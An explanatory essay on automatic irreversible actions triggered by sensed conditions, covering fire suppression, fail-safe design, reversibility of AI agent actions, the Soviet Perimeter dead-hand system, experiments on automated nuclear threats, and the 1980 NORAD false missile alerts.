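# Irreversible automatic actions triggered by a detected condition

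## Systems that act when they detect a condition

Many machines and programs act automatically when they detect a particular condition. A relay disconnects a power line after a lightning strike, a lawnmower stops its blade when the user lets go of the handle, and a bank's software blocks a card when a purchase looks like fraud. People automate such actions because a human would respond too slowly, or might be asleep, absent or dead when the action is needed. These systems respond to measurements, which may be brief or wrong, or have an innocent explanation. A mistake is mostly a nuisance if somebody can undo the action, but if nobody can, a great deal depends on the safeguards the designer put between the measurement and the action.

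### From the condition to the commit point

Engineers who build safety systems usually draw three boxes. In NTNU's *Concepts and Requirements*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, these are sensors that pick up a possible undesired event, a logic solver that interprets their signals, and final elements such as valves or circuit breakers that carry out the response. That is enough for building the hardware. Judging whether the hardware ought to act takes two more things, one at each end: the state of the world that the measurement stands in for, and the moment after which nobody can call the response back. With a waiting period added, the chain has six parts:

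1. The trigger condition is the state of the world that, in the designer's view, justifies the action, such as "there is a fire in this room".
2. The proxy signal is what the system measures in place of the trigger condition.
3. The decision rule sets how strong the signal must be, and how many sensors must give it.
4. The confirmation delay is the time for which the signal must persist before the system acts.
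5. The action is whatever the system then does.
6. The commit point is the moment after which nobody can stop the action.

Fire sprinklers are a familiar but poor example, because a detector alone does not release the water. An ordinary sprinkler opens at 135 to 165 °F (57 to 74 °C), and neither smoke nor a smoke alarm can set it off, according to the City of Charleston's *How Fire Sprinklers Work*. Museums and data centres often have "pre-action" sprinklers. In these, according to ASSP's *10 things safety professionals should know about fire sprinkler systems*, a smoke or heat detector only fills the pipes, and the sprinkler itself must still open.

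In a computer room with gas suppression, smoke detectors trigger the discharge. The gas, called a clean agent, puts out a fire without leaving residue on the equipment. Unified Facilities Guide Specifications' *Clean Agent Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2026), a template for US military building contracts, calls for the first smoke detector to sound the alarm in the room and the building. A second detector then sets off a pre-discharge alarm, shuts down the ventilation and starts a countdown of at most 60 seconds. The system releases the gas when the countdown ends, unless someone aborts the discharge first.

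Suppose a humidifier in that room bursts and fills one corner with steam. There is no fire, so the trigger condition is absent, but the proxy signal is present because many smoke detectors sense light scattered by airborne particles, and water droplets also scatter light. The decision rule requires two detectors, which protects against one faulty unit but not against a cloud that drifts from one detector to the next. The countdown starts, and a person can press abort until it ends. The valve then opens. This is the commit point, after which pressing abort has no effect.

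This countdown gives people time to leave or intervene, but the specified sequence has no step in which the panel checks whether the smoke is still there, so in an empty building nothing confirms the alarm. *The Alarm that Doesn't Cry Wolf* (Moore, 2011) describes a true confirmation delay, called "alarm verification", in which the panel holds the alarm back for one minute, tries to reset the detector, and passes the alarm on only if smoke is still present. Any such delay is limited by what the process industry calls the process safety time, the time allowed for bringing the plant to a safe state, because sensing, waiting and acting must all fit within it.

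### Transients and ambiguous states

A transient is a signal that meets the trigger condition and then clears on its own. Moore's examples are a flash of steam from a bathroom and someone walking under a detector with a lit cigar. Waiting a minute before acting keeps the system from responding to either, but it also delays the response to a real fire.

In an ambiguous state, the evidence fits both the trigger condition and an innocent cause, and waiting may not resolve it. *Fixed Gaseous Fire Extinguishing Systems* (2020), guidance from the FIA, the British fire industry's trade body, gives examples from data centres. A failing power unit can arc, put itself out, and leave a cloud of smoke large enough to reach several detectors. Broken air-conditioning pipework can release enough refrigerant to set off many detectors in quick succession. A minute later the cloud may well still be there,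 and the detectors give the same reading as they would if a fire were still burning. Only a different kind of evidence, such as a temperature reading or a person looking through the door, can distinguish the two cases. The FIA adds that the site's own procedures would probably have evacuated the people who could have looked.

Kitchens produce the same problem daily. In NIST's *New Smoke Alarms Are Better at Detecting Fires*, Amy Mensch, an engineer at the US standards agency, says that "cooking is almost a fire". Moore's remedy for places with harmless smoke is a multicriteria detector, which must sense heat or carbon monoxide as well as smoke before it signals. That helps as long as the harmless source does not also give off whatever the extra sensor detects. Moore's example is a smoking fireplace, which gives off both heat and carbon monoxide, so it may support his point less well than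 he intends.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* similarly advises cloud developers to retry a step that fails for a transient reason, and to pause for human review when a case is ambiguous or the stakes are high. When a signal first appears, nobody can tell whether it is transient or ambiguous. Waiting shows only whether it clears, as a transient signal would. If it persists, a longer delay does not resolve the ambiguity and postpones the response to a real emergency.

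### False trips and missed trips

A false trip is an action taken when the condition is absent, and a missed trip is a failure to act when it is present. Power engineers have a separate word for avoiding each. *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010), published by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, defines "security" as the certainty that a relay will not operate incorrectly and "dependability" as the certainty that it will operate correctly. Dependability includes operating at the designed speed, so a late trip counts as a kind of missed trip.

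Reducing one error usually raises the other, because the same setting governs both. A smoke alarm that responds to thinner smoke catches more fires early but also goes off more often for burnt toast. The same trade-off applies to the number of sensors that must signal before a system acts. Suppose a system has *n* sensors and acts when *k* of them signal. Lundteigen and Rausand show in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that it can still act with *n* − *k* sensors dead, and can ignore *k* − 1 sensors that signal for no reason. These two tolerances always add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, raising one lowers the other by the same amount. With two detectors, a system that acts on either signal tolerates a dead detector but not a false alarm, while one that requires both signals does the reverse. Adding a third detector and requiring two signals out of three lets the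 system tolerate one failure of either kind.

Better sensors can reduce the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. In 2016, NIST tested 45 home smoke alarms against a stricter fire-detection standard, and none passed. Newer models that do pass catch more fires than the old ones, with about as many nuisance alarms during cooking.

On power grids, false trips are much more common than failures to trip. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category of reported misoperations. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) lists 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations of protective equipment on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Only six of the misoperations were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault. That was more than usual, and WECC rates these as more severe because they leave the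 fault on the system for longer.

Counting errors does not settle which kind matters more, and people disagree about this in data centres. Uptime Institute's *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018) reports three times as many accidental discharges as fires and advises most data centre operators to do without gas. FIA holds that the losses from a fire in an unprotected area far outweigh the cost of unwanted discharges. They disagree partly because FIA compares gas with no protection, while Uptime Institute compares it with water.

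According to Uptime Institute, refilling one 900-pound tank would have cost an owner almost $25,000. At that rate, refilling the 2,200 pounds of gas for a 4,200-square-foot room would cost roughly $61,000. If there are three accidental discharges for every fire, a gas system must save about $183,000 more per fire than a water system just to cover the refills after those accidents. Inert gases, which come out at higher pressure, can also wreck hard drives with noise and vibration. One accidental discharge during testing took a bank's data centre in Eastern Europe offline for several days.

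False trips also lead to missed trips later. NIST notes that people who get repeated nuisance alarms tend to disable the device. FIA warns of industrial staff who switch a gas system to manual operation to avoid an unwanted discharge and then leave the building empty.

### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A designer also has to decide what happens when the system loses power, contact or its operator. A fail-safe design stops the dangerous action. If someone pushing a lawn mower falls, they let go of the lever on the handle and the blade stops. A fail-deadly design triggers the action instead. The US Strategic Air Command developed such a device for its nuclear bombers. Once armed, it would detonate the weapons on board if the aircraft dropped below a set altitude, as it would if shot down.

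Jigar, Liu and Lundteigen (2016) point out in *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* that a plant designed to fail safe, by shutting down whenever it loses power or certain components fail, is prone to shutting down for no good reason. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, nevertheless classes these shutdowns as "safe failures", on the assumption that they leave the plant in a safe state. Lundteigen and Rausand give the counterexample of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving. Calling a system "fail-safe" assumes that a safe state exists and that the action leads to it, which is not obvious for a moving car or a missile force.

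### What can be undone

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a paper on AI agents, defines three grades of action. An action is reversible if another action can restore the world to exactly how it was before. It is compensable if no action can do that but a further action can leave the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation would take too many resources.

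*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state. Somebody must have recorded that state in full. Whoever acted must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure, because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. If a program creates a database table, someone adds a row to it, and the program then deletes the table, the database looks exactly as it did at the start, but the added row is lost.

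An action can be compensable without being fully reversible. In Microsoft's example, cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund. The gas discharge is compensable because the gas can be replaced, but it is irreversible if it ruins a disk holding data that had no copy. Waghmare and Sufi grade such mixed cases by their worst effect, which seems right, but grading takes judgement. When Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving an AI's proposals, only 75 of the ratings matched the project's own draft labels, and 67 were more severe.

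An action's reversibility can also change with time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks a draft memo as fully reversible, the release of a wire payment as irreversible, and a trade still within its cancellation window as in between. The trade passes its commit point when that window closes, although nothing visible happens then.

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* describes a long software operation as a sequence of steps, one of which is the "pivot transaction", the point of no return. If a step fails before the pivot, the system compensates for the steps already done. After the pivot, the remaining steps must complete. Microsoft's design rule is to place irreversible steps after every critical check has succeeded.

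### Four kinds of triggered system

The same chain runs through four kinds of system that otherwise have little in common.

A dead-hand system launches nuclear retaliation, or lets others launch it, when its sensors indicate an attack and the country's leaders have gone silent. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built and Russia inherited.

A deadman switch acts when an expected signal from a person or system stops. Examples include the lever on a lawn mower and the abort button in a computer room, which someone must keep pressing to hold off the fire-suppression gas.

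An electrical circuit breaker disconnects part of a network when a relay senses the abnormal current or voltage of a fault. Stock exchanges use the same name for rules that pause trading after a steep fall in prices.

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools that change files, accounts or other systems. An agent given a standing instruction such as "lock any account that looks compromised" infers the condition from whatever logs and messages it reads, rather than from a fixed proxy signal.

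| System | What it detects | What it does | How fast it must act | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-hand system | Signs of a nuclear attack, and silence from the leadership | Launches retaliation or enables others to | Before the attack destroys the means of launching | No |
| Deadman switch on a mower | A released lever | Stops the blade | Within three seconds, under US law | Yes, by restarting |
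| Electrical circuit breaker | Abnormal current or voltage | Disconnects the faulty part | In a fraction of a second | Yes, by closing it again, though not the effects of the outage |
| AI agent | A condition the model infers from text and data | Anything its tools allow | Depends on the task, often with no physical deadline | Depends on the tool, from a discarded draft to a released payment |

In these systems, how fast an action must happen is separate from whether it can be undone. The breaker has to act faster than any person could, but an operator can close it again. An agent about to release a payment could often wait an hour with little harm, and it cannot count on getting the money back. People are usually left out because there is no time to consult them, but that reason is weak in some of the cases where a mistake is permanent. For every system in the table, the designer has to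 decide what must be true before the machine may pass the commit point without asking a person.

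## Whether an irreversible response should be automatic

Nuclear retaliation is the hardest case for deciding whether to automate an irreversible response. Within half an hour of the first warning, a surprise attack could kill everyone with the authority to order a reply, which is a serious reason to prepare the reply in advance. But the reply would itself kill millions of people, and nobody could recall the missiles if the warning proved false. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union addressed this problem by developing Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which automated most of the steps from sensor to launch. People who knew the system disagree about whether it also automated the last step.

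### How Perimeter worked

The fullest public description comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces who helped to build the system. According to Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, it came into service in 1985 and would work in this order:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it lies semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors watch for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
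3. If the sensors indicate an explosion, the system tests whether any communication link to the war room of the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces, still works.
4. If a link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system treats the leadership as alive and shuts down.
5. If every link is dead, the system hands launch authority to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
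6. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos, fly over the country and radio launch orders to whatever missiles have survived.

Perimeter was meant to respond if a nuclear attack had destroyed the Soviet leadership. As proxies for this, it required signs of explosions and a loss of communications together, so neither an earthquake mistaken for an explosion nor a cut cable would have been enough alone. The response became irreversible when the command rockets launched.

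The designers had to allow for very little time. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, gave the timings in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Colonel General* Korobushin, a December 1992 record. Soviet satellites could detect American missiles about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to the launch sites, and the missiles needed another 60 seconds to get ready. That left the leaders 12 minutes and 47 seconds to decide, which Korobushin considered enough.

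In December 1983 the United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, much closer to Moscow. Thompson reports that Kremlin planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact. The same subtraction from 10 minutes leaves 8 minutes and 47 seconds, before allowing any time to wake people up.

### Whether a person had to press the button

Korobushin gave those timings to John Hines, who interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon contractor BDM. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, later published the interview records. The witnesses disagree about whether the sensors could launch the command rockets with nobody involved.

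Korobushin said that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the system, and "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was off and would be active only in a crisis.

Nine months later Hines put the question to Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov*, he says that two senior officials approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and that it "was never realized". Akhromeev had followed the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed.

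*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet military deployed an automatic trigger. General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems, "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped work on them. Several other witnesses said that the military had deployed the trigger, for use only in crises.

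Yarynich's account to Thompson fits Surikov's and Danilevich's. The high command turned down several fully automatic designs before 1985 and accepted a system in which the people in the bunker "can" launch, a word Yarynich stressed. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the subject, told ABC News that the duty officers were "the so-called human firewall" (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, 2009). Hoffman uses the name Dead Hand for the fully automatic version that the Soviets rejected, while Korobushin used it for the system in service. Some of the contradiction between the accounts may come from this difference in naming.

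The semi-automatic version is better supported, since two of the people who describe a rejected automatic design had worked on these systems. But it still rests on memories and, in Hines's case, on summaries written from notes. It is also uncertain how much of a safeguard the human step was. The officer would be alone underground with a checklist and every sign that the country above had been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, he answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

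Less is known about Perimeter's present state. In 2009 Hoffman saw some signs that Russia was shutting parts of it down, while Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who had written about it since 1993, believed that it was essentially unchanged. Later statements from Russia support Blair's view. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was operational. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a news agency report that Perimeter has been modernised, based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces. In November 2020, Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control however modern it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). These sources don't establish what sensors the system now uses or whether the bunker is still staffed.

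### The arguments for automating

The simplest argument for an automatic response is that an enemy might be tempted to kill a few hundred people in one city if doing so would prevent any reply. An automatic reply removes that temptation if the enemy knows about it. The fear of losing the means to reply can also make the threatened side more dangerous. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not trust their forces to survive an attack and still respond, and that the Soviet posture was therefore to strike first.

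A second argument concerns whether the enemy will believe a threat. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a country that can hit back is close to suicide, so that country may reasonably assume the threat is a bluff. The American economist Thomas Schelling looked for ways to make such threats believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. One of them cannot plausibly threaten to jump, but can move towards the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". His other well-known example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

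Handing the launch decision to a computer is the extreme version of throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) quotes the political scientist Dan Reiter as saying that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Herman Kahn, the American strategist who wrote *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), took the idea to its limit by imagining a doomsday machine that would destroy all human life if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening, persuasive and hard to stop, as a deterrent should be, but he rejected it because nobody could control it once deterrence had failed.

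Schelling's climber and driver illustrate different reasons for automating a response. The climber, roped to a rival near a cliff edge, makes a threat that works because both might fall by accident, so an automatic system built on this model relies on the risk of a false trigger. The driver in a game of chicken commits to going straight so that the other car will swerve, and the chance of an accident doesn't help him. A government that automates retaliation for the driver's reason still risks retaliating by accident.

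Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson a different reason, which may be the best of the three. They said that Perimeter existed to restrain the Soviet leadership or, in Zheleznyakov's words, "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". A leader who sees an ambiguous radar signal and believes that waiting could mean losing the ability to reply is under pressure to launch at once. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, because if the signal was a flock of geese, nothing explodes and the system stands down, while if the attack was real, the reply follows even if the leader is dead.

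Automation used this way delays the irreversible step and bases it on strong rather than weak evidence, because sensors can confirm an explosion on home soil far more easily than a launch on another continent. Blair told ABC News that the system made a launch on false warning less likely by relieving the pressure on Russian leaders, and that in a sense it "made everyone safer". He also called its continued existence a symptom of grave danger, since it is useful only to countries that keep missiles ready to fire within minutes.

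### The proposal for an American dead hand

In 2019 two American defence scholars, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise their case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones are cutting the time available to respond, and an attack might cripple command and communications before a president could act.

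Very few scholars agree. In a 2021 reply, Jessica Cox and Heather Williams wrote that AI could improve early warning, find weak points in command systems and help verify arms control, but that accountable humans must decide whether to use the weapons. Their objection is partly moral, so better software would not answer it.

Other objections are technical. There has been almost no nuclear war for a model to learn from. A system that learns from data is also harder to inspect than a fixed set of rules like Perimeter's. Poorly chosen data can mislead even a simple program. The Soviets had one, called VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that its operators fed it selective data that confirmed what they already believed, and that its bias contributed to the war scare of 1983.

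An automatic launcher would also be an attractive target for hackers. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran war games with officers, officials and academics, and gave some groups a way to hack into the opponent's nuclear command system. Many used it in a tense crisis. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack.

The United States had already found another way to protect its ability to retaliate. From 1961 to 1990, Thompson writes, it kept aircraft in the air around the clock, with crews who could order a launch if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. It also had command rockets, and seismic and radiation sensors around the world. It never joined these parts into an automatic system because it feared accidents. It told the Soviets about the aircraft so that they would act as a deterrent.

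Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning times have shrunk, but automation helps less with that than it seems to. To launch before the enemy's missiles land, a machine has to rely on early-warning sensors, which produced serious false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Waiting for explosions provides much better evidence, but by then the missiles have landed and the short warning time no longer matters. All that is needed then is a survivor with the authority to decide, and an aircraft crew or a bunker can provide one.

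### What happened when researchers tested the threat

No government has openly threatened another with an automatic launch system that it had switched on, so there is no historical evidence on whether such a threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments instead, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.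 In the automated version, they also confirmed that the launch system was on.

| Study | Sample | Effect of automation on perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Effect on willingness to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, September 2023 | 800 members of the UK public | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower: 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% |
| Second, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the UK public | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant |
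| Third, October 2024 | 117 UK members of parliament | No significant change, at about 39% in both versions | About 9 points fewer supported crossing |

The second study made the test stricter by leaving out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. In the third study, each member of parliament saw both versions in random order, which gets more information from a small sample.

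The politicians thought an automated threat no more likely to end in a nuclear attack, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that the novelty of the threat would make retreat easier to explain to voters. The survey does not show which explanation is right. Schwartz and Horowitz also found that an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised the perceived chance of an attack by about 3.6 points compared with an earlier, vaguer warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear use. Automating the threat added only about half a point.

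In the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the British public still supported crossing the line, so many were willing to fight even under the automated threat. The scenario also told respondents that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that no state would hand over its source code to prove that it had such a system, and that if automated threats work, states have a reason to bluff about having them.

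The experiments also tested a different use of automation from the one Lowther and McGiffin proposed. Putin's threat is meant to protect an invasion, whereas a dead hand retaliates for a nuclear attack. The results are therefore evidence that an aggressor might gain something from automation, but only indirect evidence that automation would deter a first strike.

### Credibility, secrecy and false trips

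Making a threat credible does not make it less likely to be carried out by mistake, and the public in the first study seem to have understood this. Automation added over 13 points to their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake when NATO had not crossed the line. It added about as much to their estimate of the chance of an attack after NATO had crossed it.

This fits poorly with the commitment argument. Giving in to a threat makes sense if it makes the attack less likely, so a careful target would compare the risk of attack if it gives in with the risk if it doesn't. Automation hardly changed the difference between the two, yet respondents became more opposed to crossing the line, perhaps out of dread. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could persuade a target to back down. That would be sensible if it led the other side to switch the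 machine off, but if the machine stays on, the target has conceded and is still at risk.

Secrecy causes a separate problem, because a system cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but delays announcing it. The real Soviet Union never announced Perimeter. George Shultz, the US secretary of state for most of the Reagan years, told Thompson that he had never heard of it, and even the chief Soviet arms negotiator of the time did not know about it. Publicity also carries a risk, and the Soviets kept quiet partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable the system.

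The commitment argument therefore cannot explain or justify Perimeter as the Soviets ran it. The argument from patience can, because it only requires the country's own leaders to know about the system. Perimeter has since lost much of its secrecy. Yarynich wanted Russia to publicise it so that it would deter others too. In 2025 the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

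A rough calculation helps to compare these benefits with the risk of a false trip. The numbers are invented. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a deliberate nuclear attack, and *r* the fraction by which an automatic reply reduces it. Let *w* be the yearly chance of a frightening but false warning, and *q* the chance that leaders launch on such a warning, which falls to *p* when they know that a reply is assured. If all nuclear wars count as equally bad, the system lowers the total risk when its own yearly chance of a false trip, *s*, satisfies

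*s* < *a* × *r* + *w* × (*q* − *p*)

Suppose *a* is 1 in 1,000, *r* is a tenth, a false warning comes once in ten years, and the chance of launching on it falls from 5 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The first term is then 1 in 10,000 and the second is 4 in 10,000, so the system does more good than harm if its chance of misfiring is below 5 in 10,000 a year. In this example, most of the benefit comes from letting leaders wait.

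If the system is secret, the first term disappears. If the country would not launch on an ambiguous warning anyway, perhaps because its submarines would survive any attack, the second term disappears, and the whole allowance is 1 in 10,000. No test programme could show that a machine is that reliable, since the real conditions have never occurred. Switching it on only in a crisis reduces the hours in which it can misfire, but cut cables and real explosions near sensors are also more likely then. RAND, the US research organisation, models a false indication of attack from Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

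### Human control of nuclear launch in late 2026

Most governments have opposed automatic launch, though in fairly mild language. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have also made public commitments, but Russia, the only country known to have built a dead hand system, has not.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a US president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress later said in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action when the military carries out such a decision. Both are statements of policy rather than bans.

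Schwartz and Horowitz want more of the nuclear powers to sign a binding treaty and write the rule into domestic law. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but hope that a formal promise would at least give states more to lose by cheating. They also recommend that nuclear states make their forces harder to destroy in a first strike. That seems the sounder proposal, because it doesn't depend on promises and it removes the main reason to want a dead hand.

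Even when a person takes the last step, much of the process before it can be automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what they detect. AI could help those operators by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or by spotting a faulty sensor. But judging whether a recognised launch is a real threat takes political and military context that the software may lack.

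In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that a human in the loop amounts to meaningful control if leaders depend on assessments produced by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that they cannot keep up without it. She calls for fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, meaning comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how a nuclear weapon could go off through accident, misjudgement or unauthorised action. Earlier reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately. Williams thinks AI may have undermined both assumptions, so the new reviews would need to trace where AI already feeds into warning, intelligence and targeting.

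### When automation is defensible

Automating an irreversible action is easiest to defend when people would be too slow, when failing to act would do more harm than acting by mistake, and when the system can verify that the triggering condition is present. An airbag meets these conditions fairly well. It must inflate within a few hundredths of a second, the driver can die if it fails to inflate in a crash, and a sensor can directly measure the sudden deceleration. Automatic deployment is accepted even though airbags sometimes injure people.

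The case for automating nuclear retaliation is weaker. People are too slow only if the missiles have to launch before the enemy's arrive. Perimeter's evidence is good because the system waits for explosions. Once a system waits that long, a person can make the final decision, as the bunker officers and the American aircrews were there to do. Automation can still help earlier by detecting the explosions, testing the communication links and passing authority to someone who is alive.

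The harm from a missed trip is also less clear than it seems, whereas a false trip starts the war that the system was meant to prevent. Retaliating after a nuclear attack does not bring back the dead. Its value lies almost entirely in deterring the attack beforehand, and retaliation that is only likely may be enough to deter an enemy.

Of these conditions, Perimeter comes closest to meeting verification. Several kinds of sensor can detect the same nearby nuclear explosion, but they cannot establish who sent the weapon or whether the explosion was an attack or an accident. Losing contact with the leadership is much weaker evidence. A designer who accepts these conditions would automate every step before the launch of the command rockets and leave the launch to the people in the bunker.

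## False alarms in missile warning and what exposed them

A country that plans to launch before enemy missiles land has to rely on its early-warning sensors, and warning systems have reported attacks that never happened. Most of the well-documented cases come from the United States in 1979 and 1980, when duty officers several times had a few minutes to determine whether Soviet missiles were on the way. They were right each time, and nobody took an irreversible step. The useful part of this record for a designer is how the officers recognized the false alarms, since an automatic system would have had to do so from the same data.

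### Two kinds of sensor and three kinds of conference

In June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate two recent alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system that relied on two different physical effects. Satellites detected the infrared light of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and some minutes later radars on the ground detected the missile itself. The radars provided independent confirmation, because several things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look like a rocket motor to an infrared sensor, but a radar can't track a patch of bright light.

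The data went to four command posts. The main one belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. All four received data directly from the satellites and from the radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles. The remaining radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed everything and sent its results to the other three. An officer at SAC could compare two displays, one straight from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

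When something looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts held a telephone conference, which had three levels:

1. In a missile display conference, the duty officers evaluated the data until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat.
2. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect American forces.
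3. A missile attack conference brought in all the senior officials, including the president.

Display conferences, the first level, were routine. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. They averaged about seven conferences a day, including one about a possible threat roughly every four days. Only four alarms in those eighteen months reached the second level. Hart and Goldwater write that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, but the National Security Archive's *2024 postings and publications* (2024) mentions one that President Jimmy Carter joined by phone in October 1977, which may have been a drill.

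The counts were high because the satellites had to be sensitive. A setting that filtered out every forest fire might also filter out a missile, so the officers accepted frequent detections that turned out to be harmless. Separately, NORAD thought that faults inside the computers and communication lines produced false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these incidents before June 1980.

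### The faulty chip of June 1980

On 28 May 1980, SAC's display showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the display at the alternate centre in Maryland showed 9,000. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described the episode to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The officers recognised an anomaly and took no alert action, while NORAD began a technical investigation. They were right to take no alert action, but the brief signal was the first symptom of a fault that returned six days later and lasted much longer.

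The 3 June timeline below combines Hart and Goldwater's account, Brown's memo and Budura's chronology in the NORAD briefing paper *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The times are US Eastern, and the accounts differ by a minute or so.

| Time | What happened on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's display shows two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it shows 200. SAC calls NORAD, which has no sign of any launch. |
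| 2:27 | SAC sounds the alarm. Crews go to their bombers and tanker aircraft and start the engines. |
| 2:29 | SAC's display has cleared. The crews shut down the engines but stay in the aircraft. |
| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles. |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines. |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards, the display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already. |
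| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false. |
| 2:43 | The false displays stop. |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference. |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack. |
| 2:57 | The conference ends. |
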